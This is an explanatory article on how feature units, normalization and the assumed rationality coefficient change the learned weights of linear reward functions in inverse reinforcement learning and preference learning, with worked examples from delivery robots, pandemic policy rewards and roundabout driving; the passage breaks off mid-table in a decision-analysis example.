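# How feature units, normalization and assumed rationality affect the reading of reward weights

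## What is a reward weight and how is it learned?

A reward function assigns a number to the behaviour of a robot or other agent, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, so the reward function largely determines what the agent does. Reward functions are hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a competent driver trades off following distance, speed, lane position and the number of lane changes, but would struggle to put numbers on those trade-offs.

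Researchers therefore also work on the reverse problem, which is to infer a reward function that would explain what people do or prefer. This is called inverse reinforcement learning when the evidence is demonstrations, and preference learning when the evidence is answers to questions like "which of these two do you prefer?" Both methods often produce a short list of numbers, one for each named quantity, and people read the list as a ranking of what matters. Whether that reading is justified depends partly on choices the designer makes before any learning starts.

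### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, for example one trip by a delivery robot from the depot to a front door. A feature is a named quantity that a program can compute from a trajectory. Suppose the robot's designers pick travel time in seconds, energy in kilojoules (kJ), and the number of jolts to the parcel. The value of each of these features for the whole trip is the sum of its values over the steps. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a trajectory entirely by these sums, collected in a vector Φ.

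A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R = w·Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₙΦₙ

A weight is measured in reward per unit of its feature. The robot's weights are −0.02 per second, −0.1 per kJ and −0.5 per jolt, all negative because more of each is worse. With these weights, three possible trips compare as follows.

| Trip | Travel time (s) | Energy (kJ) | Jolts | Reward |
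|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 20 | 2 | −9.0 |
| B | 250 | 20 | 3 | −8.5 |
| C | 200 | 40 | 3 | −9.5 |

Trip A's reward is the sum of −6 for time, −2 for energy and −1 for jolts, which is −9. Trip B is 50 seconds shorter, which adds 1.0, and has one more jolt, which subtracts 0.5, so its reward is 0.5 higher. Trip C is faster still, but it has the lowest reward because it uses twice the energy.

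Real preferences need not be linear. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) defend the linear form, arguing that it keeps the computation feasible, that a designer can move any non-linearity into the features, and that people can interpret the result. Their examples, trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars, are similar to the delivery robot's. Interpretability is mainly an advantage of small models. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a route-preference model that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. It has 360 million parameters, too many for a person to read one at a time.

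### Demonstrations from an expert who never errs

The simplest way to get weights from behaviour is to assume that the demonstrator always takes the best trajectory available. Each demonstration then yields a set of inequalities. If a person steering the robot could have taken A, B or C and took B, then R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ R(C). The first inequality implies that one jolt is no worse than 50 seconds of travel. The second implies that using 20 kJ is at least as bad as 50 seconds of travel.

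The weights −0.02, −0.1 and −0.5 satisfy both conditions. So do −0.02, −1 and 0, where energy dominates and jolts do not count. Three zeros also work, because every trip then ties for best. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) treat this ambiguity as a critical challenge for the field and credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with first noticing it in 2000.

An algorithm therefore needs some further rule for settling on one answer. Abbeel and Ng used a margin. Their method works with policies, meaning rules that fix how the agent acts in each state, and with the feature totals that each policy produces on average (later steps count for less). It runs in a loop:

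1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its average feature totals.
2. Find the weight vector, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the margin drops below a small tolerance ε.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within ε of the expert's. The mixture's reward is then also within ε of the expert's under any weights of length at most 1, including the true ones. This guarantee applies only to behaviour. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that the procedure need not recover the expert's reward function, and Rawat and Rust note that feature matching in general suffices for imitation but leaves the weights undetermined. The final weight vector is therefore a by-product of matching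 the expert's behaviour and may not describe the expert.

Inconsistent demonstrators are a separate problem. If the demonstrator takes B on Monday and A on Tuesday, with the same trips on offer, the two inequalities force a tie in which one jolt is exactly as bad as 50 seconds. After a few more lapses of different kinds, the only weights that satisfy every inequality are three zeros. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) raises this objection to margin methods, which have trouble when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The paper considers this situation common because demonstrations are imperfect and a model captures only part of what the demonstrator was responding to.

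### Demonstrations with noise

The usual remedy is to treat the choice as random, with better options more likely. Under the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from statistical physics, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′))

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have chosen. The number β is the rationality coefficient. It sets how reliably the modelled human picks the option with the higher reward, and its inverse, 1/β, is the temperature. If A, B and C are the only trips and β = 1, the probabilities are 0.31 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.19 for C (they add up to 1 before rounding). An occasional A no longer contradicts anything.

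Learning now means finding the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable. Ziebart and colleagues showed that the direction in which to adjust each weight is given by the feature's average total in the demonstrations minus the average total that the current model predicts. With the weights above, the model predicts an average travel time of about 256 seconds. If the demonstrations averaged 240 seconds, the difference would be negative, so the time weight would move further below zero, making fast trips more likely. The adjustment stops when the predicted and observed averages match for every feature.

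Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The 22 features counted miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75% for a margin method and 72% for predicting the fastest route. They presented the learned costs in seconds, fixing the scale by setting interstate driving at 65 miles per hour.

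*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) had applied the Boltzmann model to single actions a year earlier. The probability of an action grows exponentially with the reward the expert can expect after taking it. A coefficient α, which plays the role of β, expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The paper also kept a probability distribution over reward functions, where others had reported a single best guess.

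The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same route. Ziebart and colleagues describe a network with three routes of equal reward, two of which share their first road. Choosing among whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Choosing action by action gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. The same demonstrations can therefore lead to different weights, depending on whether the modeller applies the noise to whole routes or to individual actions.

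It is also unclear what the noise represents. Economists derive the same formula, the multinomial logit, by assuming that a person chooses perfectly but responds to some influences the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust point out that Ramachandran and Amir treat the randomness as the expert's error. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a third derivation, which assumes that a person settles for an average reward within some tolerance of the best. A larger tolerance gives a smaller β. They also warn that the options in a demonstration are implicit, and that a wrong guess about what the person could have done may spoil the inference.

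### Pairwise comparisons

Demonstrating takes skill. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, note that even experts find it difficult with a robot that has many joints, and that what people demonstrate tends to differ from what they prefer. Their alternative is to show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. Jeon and colleagues treat this as another case of the Boltzmann model, with only two options in the sum. Dividing top and bottom by exp(β R(A)) gives

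P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in learning from human feedback. Trip B's reward is 0.5 higher than trip A's, so with β = 1 the modelled human picks B over A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62.

Only the difference in reward enters the formula, and for a linear reward that depends only on the difference in features. Rearranging the formula shows that the logarithm of the odds of choosing B equals β w·(Φ(B) − Φ(A)). If a person chose B over A in 62 out of 100 questions, the log-odds would be about 0.49, which gives one equation relating the time weight to the jolt weight. Questions about B and C add a second equation. Questions about A and C add nothing new, because that feature difference is the sum of the other two. Determining three weights therefore takes at least one more trip with a different mix of features.

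In practice, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues pool answers about many different pairs, rather than repeating one question, and choose the weights that minimize the cross-entropy loss. These are the weights that make the answers most probable. Biyik and colleagues start with a range of plausible weight vectors, raise the probability of those that fit each answer, and choose the next question based on how much information they expect it to yield.

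Comparisons can also be treated as noiseless, meaning that the person always picks the better trip. Each answer then rules out all possible weights on one side of a flat boundary through zero, and Shi and Knox fit their weights by repeating this step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use noiseless comparisons when a language model supplies the answers, since Bradley–Terry is a model of human choice. They acknowledge that both assumptions have flaws.

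### What the rationality coefficient does

At β = 0, every option is equally likely. The modelled human picks B over A with probability 0.5, even if B takes an hour. The weights drop out of the formula, so the human's answers carry no information about them, however many we collect. As β rises, the same reward difference of 0.5 has more effect on the choice: the probability of B is 0.73 at β = 2 and above 0.99 at β = 10. As β → ∞, the human always picks the better option, however small the difference, and chooses randomly only when options are exactly tied. Jeon and colleagues show that the data then become constraints, the same inequalities that came from the expert who never errs.

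Notation varies between papers, which can cause mistakes. The formulas above multiply by β, but *Showing versus Doing* (2026) divides by a parameter λ, so λ → 0 describes the perfect chooser and λ → ∞ the random one. The paper calls λ an inverse temperature, though it behaves as a temperature. Ziebart and colleagues and Biyik and colleagues write no coefficient, which is the same as setting β = 1.

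Most methods that include β treat it as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead gives every feature its own coefficient on each question. Setting the coefficient for jolts to zero would model a person who answered without noticing the jolts.

### A tempting reading

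The delivery robot's weights are −0.5 for jolts, −0.1 for energy and −0.02 for time. In the choice between trips A and B, the time saved raised the reward by 1.0, while the extra jolt lowered it by only 0.5, even though the weight on jolts is 25 times the weight on time. Someone who saw only the weights would naturally conclude that jolts matter most to this person and time matters least. Abbeel and Ng use terms that suggest this reading when they describe the weight vector as the "relative weighting" of the things a driver cares about.

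These weights depend partly on three choices by the designers that do not reflect what the person wants. First, the designers recorded time in seconds, and recording it in minutes would have given it a different weight. Second, they used raw totals, whereas many designers normalize each feature by dividing it by its maximum, range or standard deviation. Changing the units or the normalization can change which weight is largest. Third, they set β to 1. Choice probabilities depend only on the product βw, so a different β would have scaled every weight by the same factor without changing their order.

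## What happens to a weight when its feature's unit changes?

The delivery robot's designers recorded travel time in seconds and got a weight of −0.02 per second. If they used minutes instead, Trip A would last 5 minutes rather than 300 seconds, and the weight would have to be −1.2 per minute to keep time's contribution to the reward at −6. The robot would behave exactly as before, but the weight on time would go from the smallest of the three to the largest.

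### The rescaling rule

In general, multiply feature i by a positive number c, so that Φᵢ′ = cΦᵢ, and divide its weight by the same number, so that wᵢ′ = wᵢ/c. The product does not change:

wᵢ′Φᵢ′ = (wᵢ/c)(cΦᵢ) = wᵢΦᵢ

The other terms don't change, so every trajectory keeps the same reward. The best trip, the ranking of trips and the choice probabilities under the Boltzmann model therefore stay the same too, for any value of β. For the change from seconds to minutes, c is 1/60.

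Since c can be any positive number, designers can make any of the weights the largest by choosing units. All three rows below give trips A, B and C their original rewards of −9.0, −8.5 and −9.5.

| Units | Time weight | Energy weight | Jolt weight | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seconds, kilojoules | −0.02 | −0.1 | −0.5 | jolts |
| minutes, kilojoules | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | time |
| seconds, kilowatt-hours | −0.02 | −360 | −0.5 | energy |

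Only the sign of a weight, and whether it is zero, survive every such change.

The rule applies to a reward that someone has already written down. Fitting the weights again from the same answers gives the same reward if the method only maximizes the probability of the answers, because that probability depends only on the products wᵢΦᵢ. Methods that also limit the size of the weights can give a different reward. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if the method scales the features correctly.

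### Exchange rates

The ratio of two weights, wᵢ/wⱼ, is an exchange rate, the amount of feature j that offsets one unit of feature i. Each jolt lowers the robot's reward by 0.5 and each second saved raises it by 0.02, so 25 seconds saved offset one jolt. With time in minutes, the weight on time saved becomes 1.2 and the ratio becomes 0.5/1.2 ≈ 0.417 minutes, which is still 25 seconds. The unit of reward cancels in the ratio, so multiplying all the weights by 10 also leaves the rate at 25 seconds per jolt.

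Whether the person cares more about jolts or about time depends on how many jolts and how much time are being compared. One jolt matters more to them than one second but less than one minute.

Exchange rates are also a quick way to find mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from ten papers. The one published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 per metre of progress and −0.00002 per unit of collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as ranging from 0 to 1. If so, total damage lowers the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Either the damage term is practically useless, or the code measures damage in a much smaller unit than the description suggests. Knox and colleagues calculate that seven of the nine rewards they could check, including this one, score a drive that crashes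 halfway higher than leaving the car parked.

### A published example: pandemic restrictions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a method for learning a reward without running the agent, for tasks where collecting real trajectories is slow or dangerous. It works as follows:

1. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features, each with an estimated range.
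2. A program invents trajectories by drawing feature totals at random from those ranges. It picks pairs on which the plausible reward functions disagree, and the two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features.
3. A person, a language model or a known reward function says which of the two is better, and the method fits weights to the answers.

A pair that differs in two features is in effect a question about an exchange rate.

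They tested the method on known reward functions by comparing how the learned and known rewards ranked 500 trajectories. In one test, the agent set the level of restrictions in a simulated pandemic. With 2,000 noisy answers, the rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. A language model that wrote the reward directly from a realistic description reached 0.68. These scores do not depend on the features' units because they compare only rankings.

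The known reward in this test, at each step, was

r = −10 C − 0.1 s^1.5/4^1.5 − 0.02 |s − s_previous|

C is the fraction of the population that is critically ill, and s is the stage of restrictions, from 0 (none) to 4 (strictest). Since 4^1.5 = 8, dividing by 8 makes severity run from 0 to 1. The last term penalizes changes of stage.

The weight on C is −10 when one unit of C is the entire population being critically ill. With C in percent, the weight becomes −0.1, the same as the weight on severity. The original weights of −10, −0.1 and −0.02 therefore don't show that illness counts a hundred times as much as restrictions. Two further unit changes reverse the order of all three weights.

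| Feature | Published unit | Weight | Alternative unit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | fraction of population | −10 | people per thousand | −0.01 |
| Severity | s^1.5/8, from 0 to 1 | −0.1 | s^1.5, from 0 to 8 | −0.0125 |
| Stage change | stages | −0.02 | stages | −0.02 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used a language model to describe the trade-offs in words from the reward's code. An extra 1% of the population in critical condition is as bad as maximum severity, an extra 0.2% is as bad as a change of one stage, and five such changes are as bad as maximum severity. These exchange rates hold in both versions of the table. In the alternative units, for instance, 10 more people per thousand in critical condition lower the reward by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and maximum severity lowers it by 8 × 0.0125 = 0.1.

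Units matter just as much when comparing two papers. The simulator comes from Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, whose own reward has a weight of −0.4 on critical cases. This looks 25 times weaker than −10. However, they count cases in multiples of hospital capacity, with 10 beds per 1,000 people, so one unit is 1% of the population. Per population fraction, their weight is −40, four times the later one. (The features are not quite the same, since Kompella and colleagues count only the cases above capacity.)

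Even when the units are clear, the weights may be a poor guide to what the agent will do. The pandemic reward comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They deliberately left out the political cost of tightening restrictions when few people are infected. Their larger models learned to impose restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues summarize the reward as encouraging strict restrictions even when infection rates are low. That summary fits the learned behaviour better than it fits the formula, which penalizes strictness at every step.

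### Squares and other powers

Many features are powers of a measured quantity. If a change of unit multiplies the quantity by c, its square is multiplied by c², so the weight must be divided by c² to keep the reward the same. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) learned rewards from drivers at roundabouts. Their features included the squares of the deviation from the speed limit, the acceleration and the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

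Switching these features from metres to feet multiplies each by 3.28², or about 10.8, so the weights all shrink by that factor and keep their order. Changing the unit of time rescales the weights by different factors, because speed, acceleration and jerk involve time to different powers. With time in tenths of a second, speeds are 10 times smaller, accelerations 100 times smaller and jerks 1,000 times smaller. Because the features are squared, their weights must grow by factors of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 to compensate, and the ratio of the jerk weight to the speed weight grows by a factor of 10,000. Wu and colleagues avoid this by dividing each feature by its maximum in the data before learning.

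Exchange rates for such features depend on the starting point. Going from 0 to 1 metre per second away from the speed limit adds 1 to the squared deviation, while going from 5 to 6 adds 11. Apart from the penalty for changing stage, a step at stage 1 instead of stage 0 lowers the pandemic reward as much as having an extra 0.125% of the population in critical condition, and a step at stage 4 instead of stage 3 lowers it as much as an extra 0.35%.

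Constants inside a formula can have units too. Knox and colleagues describe a reward for driving among pedestrians, from the *LeTS-Drive* paper, in which the penalty for a collision at speed v is 1000 × (v² + 0.5). They had to ask the paper's author for the unit of v, which is metres per second. The penalty at 2 metres per second is 4,500. Entering the same speed as 7.2 kilometres per hour would give 52,340. Converting the formula correctly to kilometres per hour changes both constants, giving 77.2 × (v² + 6.48).

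### Sums, averages and time steps

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues sum most features over the steps of a trajectory, while Wu and colleagues average them. An average is the sum divided by the number of steps N, so its weight must be N times larger to give the same reward. The pandemic task lasts 192 steps, so the three weights would become −1,920, −19.2 and −3.84, with their ratios unchanged.

Averaging features over time instead of summing them changes the ratios between weights if some features do not accumulate. Shi and Knox list peak acceleration among their measures, and a peak stays the same whether one sums or averages the rest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a task in which an agent doses insulin for a diabetic patient over 5,760 steps. In one of the task's rewards, averaging would change the insulin weight from −0.32 to about −1,843 but leave the one-off penalty for the patient's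 death unchanged.

When trips differ in length, averaging is no longer a change of unit. Suppose each step of the delivery robot takes one second. The average travel time per step is then 1 for every trip, so travel time no longer affects the comparison. Trip A has the least energy use and the fewest jolts per second, so it now ranks best under any negative weights, whereas trip B ranked best on totals.

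The weight on low blood sugar also depends on the length of a time step. The insulin reward uses prices from Pan and colleagues, who put a unit of insulin at $0.32 and an emergency-room visit for low blood sugar at $1,350. The formula spreads the cost of ten visits over the 105,120 five-minute steps in a year, so a step with low blood sugar costs about $0.128, and the weight on insulin is 2.5 times as large. If low blood sugar is measured in hours instead, it costs $1.54 per hour and has the larger weight. In both cases, one unit of insulin costs as much as about 12.5 minutes of low blood sugar.

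Changing the length of the time step without adjusting the weights changes the reward. In a reward for crossing intersections that Knox and colleagues describe, each step of 0.2 seconds subtracts 0.01 and a collision subtracts 10, so a collision is as bad as 200 seconds of delay. With steps of 0.1 seconds and the same weights, a collision would be only as bad as 100 seconds of delay. Readers often cannot check this, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, its discount factor (how much less later rewards count), its rules for ending a trip and the length of its steps.

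### Added constants

Some conversions also move the zero point. Suppose the delivery robot's reward had a fourth term, −0.001 per second for every degree Celsius of motor temperature. A temperature in Fahrenheit is 1.8 times the Celsius value plus 32, so the term becomes −0.00056 per degree Fahrenheit plus a constant of 0.0178 per second. In general, if a feature's value at each step changes from φ to φ′ = cφ + d, then

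wφ = (w/c)φ′ − wd/c

The last part is a constant, the same at every step, and is easy to forget. Dropping it is harmless if all trips last equally long, because every trip's total reward falls by the same amount. But the robot's trips last between 200 and 300 seconds, so dropping the constant would add 0.0178 to the existing penalty of 0.02 per second.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that the same problem arises in learning from comparisons. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for each step raises both totals equally, so the probability of preferring one over the other doesn't change. The answers therefore contain no information about the constant, although the best behaviour may depend on it. The paper's example is a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each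 step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. For the delivery robot, comparisons of only ten-second clips would contain no information about the time weight, since every clip takes the same time.

One remedy, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), is to let every trajectory continue indefinitely after the task ends, with zero reward for the extra steps. Many researchers give all trajectories the same length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* instead proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best behaviour available. If adding a constant to the reward changes the best behaviour, it also changes the regrets, so under this model people's answers depend on the constant.

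### Exponentials and logarithms

In every case so far, a new weight, sometimes with an added constant, could restore the original reward as long as the designer kept to totals or to trips of equal length. No single weight can do this for some features, such as the one Wu and colleagues use to measure how close two cars come. The feature is exp(−d), where d is the smallest distance predicted over the next second, and they do not state a length scale. With d in metres, the feature is 0.135 at 2 metres and 0.018 at 4 metres. With d in feet, it is 0.0014 and 0.000002 at the same distances. Restoring the first value would take a weight about 96 times larger, and restoring the second would take one about 9,200 times larger. Dividing the feature by its maximum does not help, because that multiplies every value by the same number.

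The choice of unit therefore changes which behaviour scores better. For example, a car could pass another at 1 metre for one step or stay 2 metres away for three steps, keeping far away the rest of the time in both cases. In metres, the feature totals are 0.37 for the close pass and 0.41 for the longer one, so the close pass scores better under any negative weight. In feet, the totals are 0.038 and 0.004, so the close pass scores worse.

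The solution is to write the length scale into the formula, as exp(−d/L). If L is 1 metre, a designer who switches to feet must also change L to 3.28 feet, and then the feature keeps its values and its weight.

Logarithms are more forgiving, since multiplying a quantity by c only adds the constant ln c to its logarithm. That no longer holds once a formula raises the logarithm to a power. The other insulin reward that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested has this form:

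−10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

where b is blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre. The penalty is zero at about 139. Many countries measure glucose in millimoles per litre, where the same reading is 7.7, and entering that number gives a penalty of about 490 at every step.

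## Does normalizing the features make their weights comparable?

Many designers normalize each feature so that its weight does not depend on the choice of unit, such as seconds or minutes. A normalized feature has no unit, so every weight is an amount of reward, and the weights look directly comparable.

However, the rescaling rule still applies. Normalization is another change of unit, to one whose size depends on the data, so dividing travel time by a maximum of 320 seconds multiplies its weight by 320.

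### Three common formulas

For each feature, let M be the largest value in the dataset, m the smallest, μ the mean and s the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean.

| Method | Normalized feature | New weight | Change in reward that the weight measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | Φ/M | wM | from zero to the largest value in the data |
| Min-max scaling | (Φ − m)/(M − m) | w(M − m) | from the smallest value to the largest |
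| Division by the standard deviation | (Φ − μ)/s | ws | from a rise of one standard deviation |

Subtracting m or μ shifts the reward by a constant. The shift matters only if a designer normalizes each time step separately and trips differ in length.

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 100 trips, 20 on each of five routes.

| Route | Travel time (s) | Energy (kJ) | Jolts |
|---|---|---|---|
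| 1 | 200 | 25 | 3 |
| 2 | 230 | 24 | 1 |
| 3 | 260 | 22 | 2 |
| 4 | 290 | 21 | 1 |
| 5 | 320 | 20 | 3 |

The same preference then has four sets of weights.

| Method | Time | Energy | Jolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seconds, kilojoules, jolts) | −0.02 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Division by the maximum | −6.4 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Min-max scaling | −2.4 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Division by the standard deviation | −0.85 | −0.19 | −0.45 |

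All three methods give time the largest weight, but they rank energy and jolts differently. Division by the maximum gives energy a larger weight than jolts because it measures energy from zero, while every trip in the log uses at least 20 kJ. Energy can subtract up to 2.5 from the reward, but 2.0 of that is the same for every trip and cannot affect the choice between trips. Measuring from zero would make sense if the robot could also stay at the depot.

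The size of a min-max weight is the size of the raw weight times the range the feature covers in a stated set of trajectories. This product is the feature's range contribution. For this log, the range contributions are 2.4 for time, 0.5 for energy and 1.0 for jolts. They do not depend on units, but they depend on which trips are in the log.

### The same preference with different data

Suppose roadworks close the fastest and slowest streets, so travel times now range only from 245 to 275 seconds, while energy and jolts vary as before. Time's range contribution falls from 2.4 to 0.6, and jolts now have the largest, at 1.0. The person would still accept 25 extra seconds to avoid a jolt, but time matters less in choosing between the available trips because their times differ less. Dividing by the maximum would barely show this change, since time's weight would only go from −6.4 to −5.5.

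A single odd trip can also reverse the order. For example, the original log could include one more trip, of 260 seconds and 22 kJ, on which the robot rolls down some steps and records 21 jolts.

| Method | Time | Jolts before | Jolts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | −6.4 | −1.5 | −10.5 |
| Min-max scaling | −2.4 | −1.0 | −10.0 |
| Division by the standard deviation | −0.84 | −0.45 | −1.04 |

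Jolts now have the largest weight under every method because of one of the 101 trips. That trip affects the standard deviation less than the range, but still enough to change the order of the weights. On the min-max scale, the jolt values for the other 100 trips all fall between 0 and 0.1.

Using the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would restore the original contributions of 2.4 and 1.0. But that range leaves out the steps, so if the robot will meet those steps again, it understates how much jolts can matter.

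### Weights from drivers at roundabouts

Wu and colleagues divided each feature by its maximum in the dataset to allow a "fair comparison" of contributions to the reward. Their data came from INTERACTION, a collection of real traffic recordings. They used 113 trajectories of cars crossing a roundabout freely and 233 pairs in which one car merged while another was already in the roundabout. They trained on 80 of the single trajectories and 150 of the pairs, and tested on the rest.

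| Feature (average over the trajectory) | Free driving | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration, squared | 1 | 1 |
| Longitudinal jerk, squared | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Lateral acceleration, squared | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Deviation from the speed limit, squared | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Closeness of the two cars | – | 0.007 |
| Closeness of their distances to the conflict point | – | 0.022 |

Longitudinal acceleration covers speeding up and braking, lateral acceleration comes from cornering, and the conflict point is where the two cars' routes meet. Drivers presumably want less of every feature, so the positive weights are probably the sizes of penalties. Longitudinal acceleration has a weight of exactly 1 in both columns, which suggests that Wu and colleagues also divided each column by its largest weight.

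Wu and colleagues conclude that people care more about longitudinal acceleration in both situations. More precisely, the free-driving weights imply that going from no longitudinal acceleration to the largest value in the data reduces the reward about seven times as much as going from the speed limit to the largest deviation from it in the data. They do not report the two maxima, so a reader cannot work out how much acceleration a driver would accept to get 1 metre per second closer to the limit.

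The maxima could also explain the order of the weights. Because the features are squares, a car that accelerates and brakes 2.7 times as hard as any other raises the maximum for acceleration about sevenfold. If the free-driving data contained one such car, leaving it out would make the weights on acceleration and speed roughly equal, provided the other maxima and the underlying preference stayed the same. Nothing in the paper indicates that there was such a car, but a reader cannot rule it out from the weights alone.

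An outlier is a much less plausible explanation for the weight of 0.001 on lateral acceleration, since one car would have to accelerate about 30 times as hard as the others. But the small weight doesn't show that drivers are indifferent to cornering forces. In free driving, the model predicted lateral acceleration with an average relative error of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for longitudinal acceleration, which had the largest weight. A car's lateral acceleration depends on its speed and on how sharply its path curves, so a model that predicts those well may also predict lateral acceleration well with almost no separate weight on it. Wu and colleagues also added a penalty on the sizes of the weights, which tends to push small ones towards zero.

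The dataset's range may also differ from the range available to each driver. Under the Boltzmann model, each driver picks from trajectories that share the same start and goal, but a maximum over the whole dataset also reflects differences between cars, such as their speeds when the recording began. If most drivers could change their average squared acceleration by only a tenth of the maximum, the feature could change their reward by only 0.1. Wu and colleagues generated sets of alternative trajectories to fit the model, so they could have calculated a range for each choice.

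They also write that merging drivers pay more attention to the future interaction distance (the last feature in the table) and less to jerk and lateral acceleration. This is true within the merging column, where the weights are 0.022, 0.007 and 0.002 respectively, though speed has a larger weight than all three. It would be wrong as a comparison with free driving, because lateral acceleration has a higher weight in merging.

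### Why decision analysts want a stated range

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several competing goals, face the same problem when they ask for weights directly. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe the usual model, which converts an option's level on each measure to a value, multiplies each value by its weight, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. If each value rises linearly from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, the model is a linear reward with min-max features.

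An importance weight comes from asking how much more one measure matters than another, without mentioning ranges. Parnell and Trainor say that such a weight has no mathematical definition. They recommend swing weights, which compare improvements from the worst level to the best. For the five delivery routes, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Describe a trip with the worst level of everything, which is 320 seconds, 25 kJ and 3 jolts.
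2. Ask which one feature the person would most like to improve to its best level. Someone with the robot's weights would choose time, since cutting it to 200 seconds raises the reward by 2.4.
3. Give that improvement 100 points and ask for the value of the others on the same scale. Going from 3 jolts to 1 would get 42 points, and going from 25 kJ to 20 would get 21.
4. Divide by the total, which gives 0.61 for time, 0.26 for jolts and 0.13 for energy.

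Swing weights are therefore range contributions that add up to 1. If travel times varied by only 30 seconds, the weight on time would fall to 0.29 and the weight on jolts would rise to 0.48.

Exchange rates, which Keeney (2002) calls value trade-offs in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, do not require a range and should not change with it. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, argues that the rate should be the same whatever other options are available, because the value of an hour or a dollar comes from what a person can do with it. When the range of times shrinks, the swing weight on time has to fall to keep the exchange rate at 25 seconds per jolt.

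In experiments, people adjust their weights too little when the ranges of the attributes change. Von Nitzsch and Weber found this with both of the weighting methods they tested in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports their results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. The values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

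Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared different ways of asking people for weights. As Baron describes the study, participants weighed a salary range of $25,000 to $35,000 against either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of vacation. Participants who rated importance directly did not give the wider vacation range more weight. If someone gives vacation half the weight of salary with both ranges, and value rises in a straight line, a day off is worth $500 with the narrow range and $250 with the wide one. Monat puts the index at 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when participants stated trade-offs.

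Designers checking learned weights with a user could have the same problem. If they ask whether jolts matter about 40% as much as time, the user may have quite different ranges in mind from those in the log. Parnell and Trainor find that even students who say they understand swing weights go back to rating importance once they start assigning numbers.

Monat accepts this evidence but concludes instead that if people resist changing their importance weights, analysts should keep those weights and change the scales. Monat calls a scale local if it runs from the worst to the best of the options at hand, and global if its ends come from the decision-maker's experience or aspirations. In one of Monat's examples of what can go wrong with local scales, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each.

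| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance (0–10) | Style (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

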